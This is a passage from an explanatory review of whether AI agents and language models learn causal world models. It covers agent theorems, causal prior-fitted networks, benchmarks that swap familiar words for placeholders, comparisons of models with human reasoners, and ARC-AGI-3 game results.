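Krueger distinguished what a model says from how it reasons. He agreed that models would probably learn to imitate human discussions of causality, and that this takes some causal reasoning. He was less sure that they would learn the abstract principles robustly, and more sceptical still that they would use those principles in their own reasoning. A model might explain confounding perfectly well and still mistake a correlation for a cause when choosing an action. Evans pointed out that language models could already solve mathematical word problems,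 which combine everyday facts with abstract reasoning, and he saw causal reasoning as no different in kind. Krueger replied that doing well on one set of problems is different from doing mathematics robustly.

Language models have become far better at mathematics since then, so Evans's comparison looks stronger than it did. Developers now also let the models act during training, for example by running code, and reward them for good results. The argument about fixed data therefore no longer covers everything the models learn from, though it still applies to subjects like medicine, which the models learn about mostly from text.

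The mathematical core of the argument has held up. In *When Do Causal World Models Help Modular LLM Agents*, Song and Cai (2026) consider AI agents that work with separate services for orders, payments and shipping. A log may show that payment comes before shipment without showing whether payment authorizes the shipment or some hidden trigger starts both. They show that under such confounding, fitting a model only to the log leaves an unavoidable error in its predictions about interventions. The agents' own actions supply the missing evidence, and the more of the possible actions they try, the better they can infer how the services affect one another.

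### What a robust agent must know

Kirk and Krueger asked what a model could learn from its training data. Richens and Everitt (2024), in *Robust agents learn causal world models*, asked instead what an agent must have learned, whatever its design and training, if it copes well with changes in its environment.

Their theorem concerns an agent that makes a decision and gets a payoff, which depends on the decision and on the state of the environment. It rests on three main assumptions:

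- The decision affects the payoff but not the parts of the environment that the payoff depends on. Predicting the weather is like this, but steering a ship isn't.
- The best decision depends on how the environment behaves, so no single choice is always right.
- The agent does nearly as well as possible after any of a very large set of changes. These include setting any variable from outside, and choosing at random between such interventions. Someone tells the agent which change has happened, but it gets no practice.

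Anyone who knows the payoffs and sees what the agent would decide after each change can then work out an approximate causal model of everything that influences the payoff, including its arrows and probabilities. The model is exact if the agent always decides perfectly. If the agent's decisions fall slightly short, the errors in the probabilities are at most roughly proportional to the shortfall, and some weak causal links may be missing. The theorem holds for almost all environments, in the same sense of "almost all" as in the causal hierarchy theorem.

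The proof looks for the point at which the agent switches from one decision to another. Suppose the captain of a fishing boat earns 1 by sailing in calm weather, loses 3 by sailing in a storm and gets nothing by staying in harbour. She should sail if the probability of a storm is below 25%. We want to know what she believes would happen if someone forced the barometer to read low. So we tell her that someone will do this and may also force the weather to stay calm. Let q be the probability that they leave the weather alone. The probability of a storm is then:

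q × P(storm | do(low reading))

The captain sails when q is small and stays in harbour once q is high enough. If she switches when q is 0.81, then P(storm | do(low reading)) must be 0.25/0.81, or 0.31, which is the right answer if air pressure causes both the low readings and the storms. If she switches at 0.38, the probability is 0.66, which is the right answer if the barometer causes the storms. We can repeat this for a high reading, and if the probability is the same, the barometer has no effect on storms.

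Proving that an agent that copes with interventions knows about interventions is partly circular, and the theorem doesn't derive causal knowledge from association alone. But Richens and Everitt show that even when an agent has a single aim, its decisions reveal how the variables behind the payoff affect one another, and not just a few facts about how each change affects that aim. They give the example of a doctor who moves to a ward where the patients have had a treatment that cures some diseases and has side effects. To judge which patients are at risk without first making random decisions to see what happens, the doctor has to know how the treatment affects the diseases and how the diseases produce the symptoms.

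The third assumption requires the captain to respond correctly even when somebody is controlling the weather, and no person or machine is that robust. Richens and Everitt expect an agent that copes with fewer changes to have learned part of the causal model, but they don't prove it.

According to the theorem, an agent that handles almost any change in a domain must end up with an accurate model of it. The strong claim is similar, but it is about what someone must know before they can reason causally at all. An agent could start with a rough sketch, or with only general assumptions, and improve its model as it learned. People who handle only the usual changes, like the cyclists who can't draw a bicycle, can manage with a less accurate model.

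The theorem also doesn't show that any agent will learn the model. Richens and Everitt point out that training across many environments gives an agent an incentive to learn a causal model, but the agent still can't learn it if the training data don't determine which model is right. In that case, the agent can't become robust either. This supports Kirk and Krueger on one point, because an agent that remains causally confused is bound to fail after some change. The theorem doesn't settle whether training on text leaves language models confused.

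### Agents with long-term goals

The captain's decision didn't affect the weather, but most agents change their surroundings. Richens, Abel and colleagues (2025) prove in *General agents contain world models* that if an agent can reach a wide enough range of long-term goals, its behaviour contains a model of its environment, even if nobody built one in. This limits how general an agent can be without a model, although Lange and Kording mention reinforcement learning systems that behave adaptively without an explicit one.

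By a world model they mean the probability that each action, in each state, leads to each possible next state. They assume that the agent sees the complete state of its environment, that there are finitely many states, that it can get from any state to any other, and that the probabilities don't change over time. The goals are sequences of up to n steps, such as reaching one state and then another. For each goal, the agent's chance of success must be at least (1 − δ) times the best possible chance, so a δ of 0.1 means that it does at least 90% as well as a perfect agent. If the true probability of some transition is p, then one can work it out from the agent's choices with an error of at most:

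√(2p(1 − p) / ((n − 1)(1 − δ)))

The proof again relies on a switch in the agent's choice. Suppose a robot's gripper picks up a cup with probability 0.8, and we want to find this out by watching which goals the robot pursues. We ask it either to press a red button and then have the gripper succeed at most k times in 100 attempts, or to press a blue button and then have it succeed more than k times. Blue is the better choice when k is small, but a perfect robot will switch to red when k reaches 80. The value of k at the switch therefore shows that the gripper works about 80% of the time.

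A less capable robot switches less precisely, but longer goals make up for this. With p at 0.8 and δ at 0.1, the error is at most 0.06 for goals of 101 steps and 0.006 for goals of 10,001. Even if the robot performs only a tenth as well as the best possible robot, the error is at most 0.018 for goals of 10,001 steps.

Agents that care only about the next step are an exception. To pick up a cup on the next move, a robot only has to know which grip is most likely to work, not how likely it is to work. Richens and colleagues prove that even a perfect agent of this kind can make choices that reveal nothing about the probabilities.

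They also tested the method on an agent in an artificial environment with 20 states and five actions. The agent failed completely at some goals, which violates the assumption about δ. They still recovered the probabilities with a low average error, and the error fell as the agent learned to handle longer goals. The result may therefore apply more widely than the proof does, although the test environment was very small.

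A world model of this kind is less than a full causal model. If a lever turns on a lamp and a buzzer at the same moment, a robot meant to sound the buzzer needs to know only that pulling the lever will do it. The robot doesn't need to know whether the lamp sets off the buzzer or the buzzer sets off the lamp unless someone changes the setup, for example by unscrewing the bulb. Richens and colleagues conclude that coping with new environments takes strictly more causal knowledge than pursuing new goals in a familiar one. Doing many different jobs in one office therefore doesn't show that an AI system could cope with an office that works differently.

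This theorem shows only that an agent's choices encode a model, which the agent may not use to plan. It doesn't explain how the agent gets the model either. Richens and colleagues do conclude that training a general agent must be at least as hard as learning an accurate model of its world. Where no one can learn such a model beforehand, the agent has to keep learning while it acts, and it can learn no faster than its surroundings respond.

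### Practising on simulated causal systems

One way to give a machine general causal assumptions is to let it practise on a huge variety of made-up systems whose workings the programmer knows. Robertson, Reuter and colleagues (2025), in *Do-PFN*, trained a neural network like this. Each round of training goes as follows:

1. A program invents a causal system with a random graph and random rules.
2. It lets the system run undisturbed and records the results in a table. Each row gives a treatment (yes or no), an outcome and some other variables.
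3. For some new cases, it sets the treatment from outside and records what happens.
4. The network gets the table and the new cases, but not the outcomes of the new cases. It predicts those, and the training procedure adjusts it to make the true outcomes more probable.

Training ends after the network has seen millions of invented systems. A user can then give it a table of real observations and describe a new case, without supplying a causal graph or training it further. The network returns the probability of each possible outcome if someone applies the treatment and if no one does. The difference between the two average outcomes is the estimated effect. Do-PFN is small by current standards, with 7.3 million adjustable numbers, and its training took 48 hours on one graphics card.

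Do-PFN did about as well on artificial data from six kinds of causal graph as methods that had the correct graph. Robertson and colleagues also trained a second network on the same kinds of invented systems, but only to predict what happens when nobody intervenes. It was significantly worse at predicting the results of interventions. This fits Kirk and Krueger's argument, since the second network lacked practice with interventions.

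Do-PFN still needs assumptions, and it gets them from the invented systems it was trained on. Suppose someone gives a network of this kind the 1,000-day record of barometer readings and storms, without the air pressure, and asks how likely a storm is if they force a low reading. The record fits both of the earlier models, which give 0.31 and 0.66. If the two kinds of system produced such records equally often in training, the best prediction is the average, about 0.48. If pressure was the common cause in nine out of ten, the best prediction is about 0.34. A longer record wouldn't change this. The mix of training systems therefore acts as a general prior, like people's expectation that causes are few and strong, and it can be wrong about the real world.

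Robertson and colleagues acknowledge that the network's success depends on how well the invented systems reflect real ones. They found that it gave suitably uncertain answers when a hidden confounder made the effect impossible to determine, but the test data came from a similar simulator. It also did well on two real datasets, about smartphone sales and law school admissions, but nobody knew the true effects, so they calculated the "correct" answers from causal graphs that researchers generally accept.

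In *CausalPFN*, Balazadeh, Kamkari and colleagues (2025) chose a narrower prior. In all their training systems, the table includes every confounder, and every kind of case might or might not get the treatment. They prove that, under mild conditions, such a network's ideal estimates approach the truth as the data grow if, and only if, the observations determine the effects in almost all of the training systems. They advise leaving out the ambiguous systems first, then including as much variety as possible. Across 310 standard tasks, CausalPFN had the best average rank for estimating how effects differ between individuals. It is also quick. In a test reported in *Joint Learning of Factual and Counterfactual Worlds for Causal Prior-data Fitted Networks* (2026), one run on a benchmark dataset took about 0.03 seconds.

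CausalPFN may still be given data from the ambiguous systems left out of its training. Balazadeh and colleagues describe an online shop that has records of which customers got a discount, what they bought and what they were like. The shop wants to know whether to offer a loyal student customer a discount on a Bluetooth speaker. If it used to send discounts to people who had already put an item in their basket, and didn't record this, the discounts will look more effective than they were. CausalPFN's training included no hidden confounders like this one, so more records will only narrow its estimates around the wrong answer.

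An independent comparison suggests that these priors matter. In *What You Observe Determines How You Identify Causal Effects*, Jung, Seo and colleagues (2026) simulated 40 causal systems and changed only which variables the networks were given, such as the confounder itself or rough indicators of it. The ranking of Do-PFN, CausalPFN and a third network changed, and none was best throughout. When the researchers then reversed the confounder's influence, CausalPFN's estimates shifted considerably, even though the treatment's true effect stayed the same. When they doubled the true effect, Do-PFN's estimates tracked the change poorly.

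On three further benchmarks that assume no hidden confounders, Do-PFN's average squared error was seven to ten times CausalPFN's. One would expect CausalPFN to do better there because it was trained under that assumption, but its larger network may also explain part of the gap.

Jung and colleagues got the most accurate estimates in three of the four main situations by combining an ordinary prediction network with the right causal formula for each. The comparison was a little unfair to Do-PFN and CausalPFN, which received the extra variables without information about their roles. But someone with a table from an unfamiliar domain may not know those roles either, and so can't choose the formula.

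These networks are general in that the same one can estimate the effects of discounts, drugs or job training. But a person has to choose what to measure and specify which column is the treatment and which is the outcome. The students who judged whether rays make viruses mutate were also given the variables and told which was the possible cause and which was the effect.

### Assumptions that suit human life

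If every learner needs a prior, we can ask why the human one works so well. Lange and Kording answer that human causal thinking is adapted to the human niche, by which they mean people's surroundings, their goals and the limits on what they can do.

They give the example of a vase that falls and breaks. A physicist could describe how its energy of motion turns into stress, which drives cracks through a network of countless molecules, but most people would say the cat knocked it off the shelf. At the level that matters to people, most events have one or a few nameable causes, so it helps to look for few causes. Objects also come in types with similar causal properties, so someone who knows about cups already knows a lot about bowls. In addition, people designed much of their surroundings for other people. A learner with human expectations will find a door handle or a light switch easy to understand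 partly because its designer had the same expectations.

People can also usually act, so they seldom have to rely on observation alone. Lange and Kording therefore think that researchers who want machines to cope with everyday life should worry less about proving that the data determine the right model and more about finding models good enough to act on. The theorems about robust agents support this view, since an agent that can tolerate some mistakes can use a rougher model.

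If Lange and Kording are right, people aren't universal causal reasoners. People's assumptions would serve them badly in a world where most events had thousands of weak causes and similar-looking things behaved quite differently. Much of genetics is like that, and there people rely more on statistics and experiments than on instinct. But this also makes human generality seem less mysterious, because it would come from assumptions that hold across most of the domains people deal with. A machine that works in those domains could use the same assumptions, whether its designers build them in or it learns them in training. For genetics, it might do better with different assumptions.

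It is easy to think of an advantage for almost any human trait after the fact, which weakens this account. Lange and Kording list 22 features of human life and match them with features of causal thinking, often using several to explain the same feature of thinking. An experimenter could test these matches by giving artificial learners one assumption at a time, such as that causes are few, and comparing how fast they learn in environments where the assumption holds and where it doesn't.

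## Language models on familiar and unfamiliar causal questions

Language models have read a great deal about some causes and very little about others. If the strong claim were true of them as well as of people, they would reason causally only about things that their training text describes in detail. A stronger criticism is that they don't reason causally even about those things. In 2023 Matej Zečević and colleagues suggested that language models may be "causal parrots". *Caliper* (Yu and Zhou, 2026) explains that this means they repeat memorized correlations instead of reasoning with a causal model.

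A model trained on many statements that smoking causes cancer can repeat this without any reasoning. Researchers therefore replace the familiar words in a question but keep its causal structure and numbers. In the barometer example, air pressure could become X1, the reading X2 and the storm X3. The probability of a storm when someone forces a low reading would still be 0.31, and the calculation would be the same. If a model does worse after this change, and the question still makes sense, the model was relying on the familiar words.

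### Replacing words with placeholders

Yu and Zhou made this change in three sets of questions, called CLadder, CRASS and e-CARE. A computer program generates the CLadder questions. Each one describes which variables affect which and gives some probabilities. The answer is yes or no, and each question belongs to one of Pearl's three levels. In CRASS, the model chooses what would have happened if something had been different, and in e-CARE it chooses the more plausible cause or effect of an everyday event. CRASS and e-CARE don't list their variables, so Yu and Zhou replaced all the nouns.

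They tested five small models (Phi-3-mini, Mistral-7B, Llama-3.1-8B, Qwen2.5-7B and Qwen2.5-14B) and nine larger ones (Llama 3.3 70B, Llama 4 Scout and Maverick, Qwen2.5-72B, Qwen3-Max, Hermes 3 405B, and DeepSeek-V3, V3.1 and V3.2). None came from OpenAI, Anthropic or Google. These are the average percentages of correct answers:

| Questions | Small models, familiar words | Small models, placeholders | Larger models, familiar words | Larger models, placeholders |
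|---|---|---|---|---|
| CLadder, interventions only | 61.8% | 54.2% | 64.2% | 57.5% |
| CRASS | 74.8% | 47.8% | 91.6% | 62.0% |
| e-CARE | 68.3% | 57.2% | 81.1% | 63.0% |

The small models' averages for CRASS and e-CARE leave out Qwen2.5-7B, which gave the same answer every time.

The biggest drops, on CRASS and e-CARE, are the weakest evidence about causal reasoning. Suppose a question says that a glass fell onto a stone floor and asks what would have happened if it had fallen onto a pillow. If the nouns are replaced with X1, X2 and X3, nobody can work out the answer. High scores with familiar words are weak evidence too. Zhao, Yan and Hu (2026), in *Contextual Causality with Large Language Models*, point out that a typical CRASS question gives a single premise and asks what would have happened without it, which is much simpler than most real counterfactuals.

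CLadder is a better test because its questions supply the structure and the numbers. The small models' drop also depended on the subject. It was 21.3 percentage points for questions about vaccines and 12.1 for smoking, while on questions about water they did 8.8 points better with placeholders. We would expect this if they had partly answered from what they had read about vaccines and smoking.

But some of the questions no longer made sense. One gives the probability that an alarm rings for people who drink coffee and for people who don't. After the replacement, the phrase "drink coffee" still appears in the data, but the question is "Will X2 coffee increase the chance of ringing X1?" The reader has to guess that X2 means drinking. Qwen2.5-14B had answered the original correctly but got this version wrong.

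Yu and Zhou reply that broken grammar can't be the main explanation, because the placeholders made almost no difference to the small models on CLadder questions that already used nonsense words. This control is weak because three of the five models scored close to chance on the nonsense questions and the other two gave nearly the same answer every time, so the models had little accuracy left to lose. Still, the low scores on nonsense words are evidence that these small models depended on familiar words.

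The models also had to answer without writing out any reasoning. DeepSeek-R1, which does write out its reasoning, lost only 3.2 points on CLadder, 15.7 on CRASS and 15.1 on e-CARE, although about a fifth of its outputs contained no usable answer. After seeing five solved examples, Qwen2.5-14B correctly answered 72.2% of the CLadder questions with placeholders, more than it had with familiar words and no examples. Yu and Zhou therefore limit their conclusion to standard tests and make no claim about what models could do with further training or better prompts.

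Removing familiar content can even help. In *CausalityCheck*, Li, Duo and colleagues (2026) took questions about short passages and replaced one meaningful name or other word in each, such as "George Washington", with an invented word. Of the 18 models they tested, 17 did better with the invented word and only Dream 7B did worse. Claude Sonnet 4.5 rose from 69.7% to 80.9%, GPT-5.1 from 70.8% to 74.5% and Gemini 3 Pro from 66.0% to 68.1%. Li and colleagues think that a real name sometimes leads models to recall facts about the person instead of using the passage.

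The two results are compatible, because Li and colleagues didn't change the rest of the passage. A model that reads about an invented general can still use information about what generals do. So it doesn't need facts about the particular person, but it may still need knowledge of the domain.

### Newer models and flaws in the questions

At least one newer model answers CLadder questions about equally well whether or not their content is familiar. In *Evaluating Causal Reasoning in LLMs*, Clarke, Karn and colleagues (2026) tested OpenAI's GPT-5.5 on several versions of the questions and let it reason before answering. It correctly answered 94.7% of a new set of ordinary questions, 94.1% of questions with nonsense words and 95.2% of questions in which the causes contradict common sense. If GPT-5.5 could reason only about familiar causes, it should have done much worse on the last two.

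However, Clarke and colleagues doubt that a high score on CLadder requires any causal reasoning. In many questions about the effect of an action, the first two numbers are the probability of the effect without the cause and with it, and comparing them gives the right answer nearly every time. This shortcut would fail for the barometer, because storms are far more common after low readings but forcing a low reading doesn't change the chance of a storm. Very few of CLadder's questions of this type can therefore be like the barometer.

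They also trained a random forest, a simple statistical method that combines many decision trees, on superficial features such as these two numbers and whether the question contains the word "increase". It got 87% of the questions right. When they removed the description of what affects what from the questions, the accuracy of five leading language models fell by only 0.6 to 4.2 points. When they removed the probabilities, which makes the answer impossible to calculate, the models still scored 11 to 21 points above chance.

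Some of these findings are compatible with causal reasoning. A person asked about smoking and cancer without being given the causal graph would fill it in from general knowledge, and would often be right. Someone who understood the graph would also compare the first two numbers when nothing else mattered. But other findings are harder to reconcile with causal reasoning. GPT-5.2 always answered one question correctly, but almost always got it wrong after the researchers deleted "hard" from "hard-working".

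CLadder has been public since 2023, so newer models may have learned its patterns in training. When Clarke and colleagues trained four models on 16,000 of its questions, all four scored above 94% on new ones, which shows that the patterns can be learned. GPT-5.5 may therefore have reached its results through causal reasoning or through learned shortcuts that work just as well with nonsense words, and neither method requires a detailed model of the domain.

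To separate the two, Clarke and colleagues used CounterBench, a newer set of counterfactual questions with abstract variable names. GPT-5.5 got 50.3% right and GPT-5.6 Sol 52.1%, close to the 50% expected by chance, even though both models could reason before answering. The researchers take this as evidence that success on CLadder doesn't carry over to CounterBench.

These scores are hard to interpret, though. Qwen2.5-3B, a far smaller model, got 50.5%, while the random forest trained on CLadder got 79.1%. When weak and strong models all score at chance, the problem may be the questions, the prompt or the scoring. GPT-5.6 Sol is the newest model in any of these studies, but developers have since released stronger ones, so the result isn't evidence of a weakness in the best models of late 2026.

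### Answers that go against common sense

Another way to separate reasoning from recall is to ask questions whose common-sense answer is wrong. In *LLMs Struggle to Balance Reasoning and World Knowledge in Causal Narrative Understanding*, Yamin, Gupta and colleagues (2026) had language models write short stories around unlikely chains of causes. In one, a stressful job leads to lack of sleep, which makes a woman happier, which improves her thinking. They then asked whether one event in a story caused another, such as whether the job made the woman happier. GPT-4o, a model from 2024, did well when the story agreed with common sense and poorly when it didn't. Asking it to reason step by step didn't solve the problem.

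GPT-4o did much better when the researchers asked it only to list the causal links in the story, then followed those links themselves to get the answer. Accuracy was then about the same on strange and ordinary stories. The method also helped with stories that mention effects before their causes. But when the researchers gave GPT-4o one of these backward stories along with its own list, the improvement disappeared. So GPT-4o could extract the right causal links and still give an answer that contradicted them.

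The questions are harder than they look because the job causes happiness only indirectly, through lack of sleep. People don't always accept such indirect causes either. For example, they may agree that wine made Brad sleep but deny that it made him dream. Three graduate students reconstructed the chains correctly more than 98% of the time, but GPT-4o also did well on that task. GPT-4o did accept indirect causes in ordinary stories, so common sense clearly affected its answers.

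In *CausalFlip*, Wang, Zhu and Li (2026) used pairs of similar questions with opposite answers. In one pair, the first question is whether an increase in umbrella sales causes traffic jams during the monsoon season, and the second is whether the monsoon season causes both. The researchers trained a model on one question from each pair and tested it on the other. A model that copied the answer to the most similar training question would get nearly every test question wrong.

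The only model tested was Llama-3.2-3B, which is very small. Before any training, it answered between 53% and 63% of questions correctly, depending on the type of causal graph. After training on answers alone, it scored between 52% and 66%, so it neither copied the answers nor learned much about causes. Training that included written reasoning helped considerably. The questions don't state the causal structure, so they test knowledge of what monsoons do as well as the ability to resist a misleading similarity.

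People can be misled in a similar way. Studdiford and Lupyan (2026), in *Reasoning as Pattern Matching*, gave everyday problems to 142 people and 46 language models. In one, the soup is on the table, Ali turns on the stove, and the soup gets either warmer or colder. The expected answer is "colder", but both people and models often got it wrong. People may have assumed that the stove mattered because it was in the story. Overall, people were right 71% of the time, compared with 87% for GPT-5.2 and 90% for DeepSeek-R1.

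Everyone in this study knew how stoves work, so sensitivity to wording doesn't show that a person or a machine lacks a model of the domain.

Studdiford and Lupyan also found that some artificial neurons in the models responded mainly to a problem's particular content, while others responded to its abstract structure. Disturbing the first kind reduced the similarity between the models' answers and people's more than disturbing the second kind did. Models can therefore contain abstract information about a situation even though this similarity depends more on neurons that respond to content. The researchers suggest that people also rely heavily on matching patterns, but they couldn't test this by disturbing people's neurons.

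### People and models on the same causal graph

Most of these tests lack a close human comparison, but in *Do Large Language Models Reason Causally Like Us?*, Dettki, Lake and colleagues (2025) gave language models a task that 48 students had done in an earlier experiment. The students learned about two causes of one effect. For example, some read that living in big cities and having little interest in religion each make it easier for people to rise in society. They then made 11 kinds of judgment on a scale from 0 to 100, such as how likely one cause was, given the effect and the other cause. The task gave no probabilities, so there were no correct numbers, but some patterns of answers make more sense than others.

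Explaining away is a sensible pattern in which finding one cause of an effect makes the other less likely. GPT-4o and Claude 3 Opus did this more than the students, while GPT-3.5 and Gemini Pro didn't do it at all. All four models also seemed to rely more than the students on what they knew about the subject. Bob Rehder and Michael Waldmann, who ran the earlier experiment, had chosen materials from weather, economics and sociology because they expected students to know little about them. The models may simply have had more knowledge to draw on.

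In *Do LLMs Share Human-Like Biases?*, Dettki, Wu and Rehder (2026) extended the comparison to more than 20 models. Most explained away more strongly than the students did. Most also treated the two causes as independent, as the instructions stated, whereas the students thought one cause was more likely when the other was present.

To compare how strictly people and models followed the stated rules, the researchers fitted the earlier rule for independent causes to their answers. With both causes present, it gives:

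P(effect) = 1 − (1 − b)(1 − m₁)(1 − m₂)

Here m₁ and m₂ are the strengths of the two causes, and b is the probability that something unmentioned produces the effect. If a cause is absent, its factor drops out. For someone who thinks that the stated causes always work and that nothing else produces the effect, both strengths are 1 and b is 0. Gemini 2.5 Pro and Gemini 2.5 Flash came close to these values. The students treated the stated causes as weaker and unmentioned causes as more likely to produce the effect.

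The students' answers can be reasonable. Suppose each cause is present half the time, and we know that the effect has occurred:

| | Stated causes always work, nothing else does (m = 1, b = 0) | Other causes matter (m = 0.6, b = 0.4) |
|---|---|---|
| Probability of the first cause if the second is absent | 1.00 | 0.66 |
| Probability of the first cause if the second is present | 0.50 | 0.54 |
| Difference | 0.50 | 0.11 |

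The students' difference was about 0.1. That looks like a mistake if the two stated causes are the only ones, as in the earlier example of the car that wouldn't start. But real situations have other possible causes, such as a faulty starter in a car, or schools and inheritance laws in a society. A model that ignores everything the question leaves out will draw conclusions that are too strong in such cases.

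This doesn't justify all of the students' answers, because the existence of other causes is no reason to think that the two stated causes are correlated. The students also may not have had other causes in mind. They answered with a slider that started at 50, which may have pulled their answers towards the middle, and the instructions didn't say whether to ignore unmentioned causes.

Dettki and colleagues also replaced the variables' names with random strings of characters and added irrelevant sentences. The irrelevant text weakened explaining away in many models and led more of them to treat the causes as connected. Asking the models to reason step by step largely restored explaining away. Gemini 2.5 Pro's pattern of answers stayed much the same across changes to the names, extra text and instructions, while Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite was far more consistent when it reasoned first. The researchers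 didn't test people on the versions with random names or irrelevant text, so we don't know whether people would have been as consistent as Gemini 2.5 Pro.

That steadiness is evidence against the strong claim for Gemini 2.5 Pro, since it can't have a detailed causal model of a domain whose variables are random strings. But the prompt supplied the causal graph, so Gemini only had to draw inferences from it.

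### Working out causes from what variables mean

Language models can also propose causal graphs. In *DMCD*, KaPatel, Nikiforova and colleagues (2026) asked GPT-5.2 to draft a graph from descriptions of the variables in a dataset. A program then tested the draft against the data, and GPT-5.2 revised it. The researchers work for a company building a product on this method.

They scored each graph from 0 to 1, with a high score only if it contained most of the correct arrows and few wrong ones. For six variables from weather stations, the method scored 0.75, compared with 0.50 for the best standard statistical method. It found nearly all the arrows in the reference graph, but about two in five of the arrows it drew weren't in that graph. An expert had drawn the reference graph, so the score measures agreement with the expert. On data from computer systems, the method scored between 0.42 and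 0.82 and beat the other methods every time.

GPT-5.2 might have remembered the published graphs. To check, the researchers replaced the variables' names with neutral labels, reworded the descriptions and left out the names of the datasets. The score for the weather data was then 0.79, so the model probably didn't need to recognize the dataset. But on one of the computer systems, the scores fell from 0.42 to 0.33 for one version of the data and from 0.61 to 0.49 for another.

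This resembles how people know what happens when a balloon lands on a porcupine. GPT-5.2 had surely read about sunlight and humidity, and it used this knowledge to build a graph for a particular set of measurements, rather than just repeating a graph from memory. This fits premise 2, that causal assumptions come from knowledge of the domain.

The method did less well on a chemical plant with 33 variables, where it scored 0.21 and the best statistical method scored 0.18. When the researchers removed the descriptions and left only labels such as X1 and X2, its score fell to 0.07. GPT-5.2 was then in much the same position as the people who had to learn how A, B and C affect one another, except that those people could change a variable and watch what happened.

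## Machines learning causes in new environments

GPT-5.2 could draft a good causal graph for weather stations because its training text covered weather. In an environment its training didn't cover, a machine would have to act and work out the rules from what changes. In March 2026 the ARC Prize Foundation, which designs tests of general intelligence for AI systems, released 135 small video games to test whether machines can do this. Its paper, *ARC-AGI-3* (2026), describes the games and how people did on them.

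### Games without instructions

The player sees a grid of 64 by 64 coloured cells. Depending on the game, the player may be able to press up to five keys, undo the last move with another key, or click on a cell. The player isn't told what the keys do or how to win. The games contain no words, numbers or recognizable pictures. Players need only what the designers call core knowledge, for example that objects persist and can collide, that things fall and bounce, and that some objects pursue goals. Nothing changes until the player makes a move. The first level of each game is easy, and later levels require the player to combine what they have learned.

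Unlike in a blicket experiment, the player has to work out from the coloured cells what the objects are and which of their features matter.

The score depends on how many moves the player needs. For each level:

score = (moves a typical successful person needed / moves the player needed)²

A player who takes 20 moves where a person took 10 scores 25%, and one who takes 100 scores 1%. Later levels count for more, so blind trial and error scores almost nothing.

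The foundation reports that people can solve 100% of the games, meaning that at least two of the ten people who tried each game finished it. The foundation tested 414 candidate games on 486 members of the public and kept only those that passed, so the games suit people by design. But OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) estimates that the average tester would score only 48% on the 25 public games, which are easier than the private ones.

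### From under 1% to 100%

When ARC-AGI-3 launched, the best AI model, Claude Opus 4.6, scored 0.5% on the private games. GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.7 did no better. ARC Prize's *Analyzing GPT-5.5 & Opus 4.7 with ARC-AGI-3* examines 160 recordings to explain why. The models usually noticed what a key did, such as rotating an object, but didn't use this to form a theory of the game. They also kept mistaking new games for old ones, including Tetris, Pong and Breakout. In one game, Opus 4.7 finished the first level in 37 moves while wrongly believing that a click teleported its character. It then got stuck on the next level, which required pushing objects.

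By the autumn the best models could solve nearly all the games. The figures in the table come from ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* and *Results*, except for two standard scores that the AI commentator Zvi Mowshowitz gave in November 2026. His *Astra 6.2's Brain Gets Smart But Its Head Gets Dumb* gives the score for GPT-6.2 Astra, quoting ARC Prize, and his *Fable 5.2 is the New Bazooka* gives the score for Claude Fable 5.2.

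| Model | Released | Standard test setup | Highest score |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6 Astra | September 2026 | 62.7% | 99.9% |
| GPT-6.2 Astra | November 2026 | 70.3% | 100% |
| Claude Fable 5.2 | November 2026 | 79% | 97.7% |

The higher scores for the two GPT models come from a setup adapted to OpenAI's models, which differs from the standard one mainly in what the model can remember. In the standard setup, a model keeps the notes it chooses to write but loses its private reasoning after every move. OpenAI found that an earlier model, GPT-5.6 Sol, had to work out the game again after each move, and that it also lost its oldest moves once the record grew too long. Keeping the reasoning and summarizing long records raised its score on the public games from 13.3% to 38.3%.

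These changes give a model a kind of memory that the human testers already had, without giving it any knowledge of the games. The adapted setup therefore allows a fairer comparison with people, while the standard one also tests how well a model takes notes. GPT-6 Astra scored at least 96.7% at every reasoning setting with the adapted setup, compared with between 17.5% and 62.7% with the standard one.

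A setup can also contain a strategy that people worked out for particular games, which makes a good score weaker evidence of the model's own ability. Researchers at Duke University built such a setup using a few of the public games. With it, Opus 4.6 went from 0% to 97.1% on a version of one game, but on another it scored 0% either way. François Chollet, who designed the test, makes the same distinction. According to The Decoder's *OpenAI claims GPT-5.6 Sol beats Opus 5 on ARC-AGI-3*, he rules out setups made for the test but accepts general settings that every customer can use.

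GPT-6 Astra also learned from very little experience. With the adapted setup, it needed fewer moves than the typical successful person on 96% of levels, and about half as many on average. But the score doesn't count thinking between moves, and Astra did a lot of it. Its run that scored 99.9% cost about $19,000 for 55 games, or roughly $340 a game, while human testers cost about $13 a game before bonuses.

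### What a game can teach about causes

Every move in these games is an intervention, so learning what the keys do is causal learning. It is an easy kind because nothing changes between moves, so players can be fairly sure that their own move caused what they just saw. The games are also deterministic, so the same move in the same position always has the same result. In games with an undo key, a player can take back a move and try a different one from exactly the same position to see what would have happened, which is impossible with something like a storm.

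The games therefore largely avoid the problems that make causal inference hard elsewhere, such as confounders and chance. A player could also know what each key does without knowing how the objects affect one another, like the earlier robot with the lever and the buzzer. Knowing only the keys is less likely to be enough in later levels, because they put the same objects into new arrangements. Astra's notes describe the objects separately from its own moves. When ARC Prize let it write programs, it wrote one for a maze game with guards, then added rules for combat and moving patrols, and used another program to check its predictions against what happened.

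### Language models and the blicket machine

The blicket task is much simpler than these games, but it allows a closer comparison with people. Early language models did badly on such causal tasks. *Separable Pathways for Causal Reasoning* (2026) recounts that in 2022 GPT-3 and PaLM couldn't work out causal structure from observations, and that in 2023 Eliza Kosoy and colleagues found the answers of Google's LaMDA very unlike young children's.

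Later models could run their own tests but had a different weakness. In *Language Agents Mirror Human Causal Reasoning Biases* (2025), GX-Chen, Lin and colleagues found that the models reliably discovered the rule when either of two blocks was enough to start the machine, but not when it needed both. Adults have the same bias towards single causes.

Samiei, Yiu and colleagues (2026), in *Human Adults and LLMs as Scientists*, repeated the comparison with newer models. There were four objects, two of which were "nexioms" (a new word for blickets), and the machine needed either one of them or both. The 102 adults in the main condition and six language models chose their own tests and decided when to stop. The table shows how often they identified both the rule and the nexioms:

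| | Either nexiom is enough | Both are needed |
|---|---|---|
| Adults | 94% | 67% |
| GPT-5 | 100% | 92% |
| GPT-5-mini | 96% | 63% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 79% | 42% |
| DeepSeek-reasoner | 100% | 33% |
| o4-mini | 75% | 25% |
| DeepSeek-chat | 46% | 4% |

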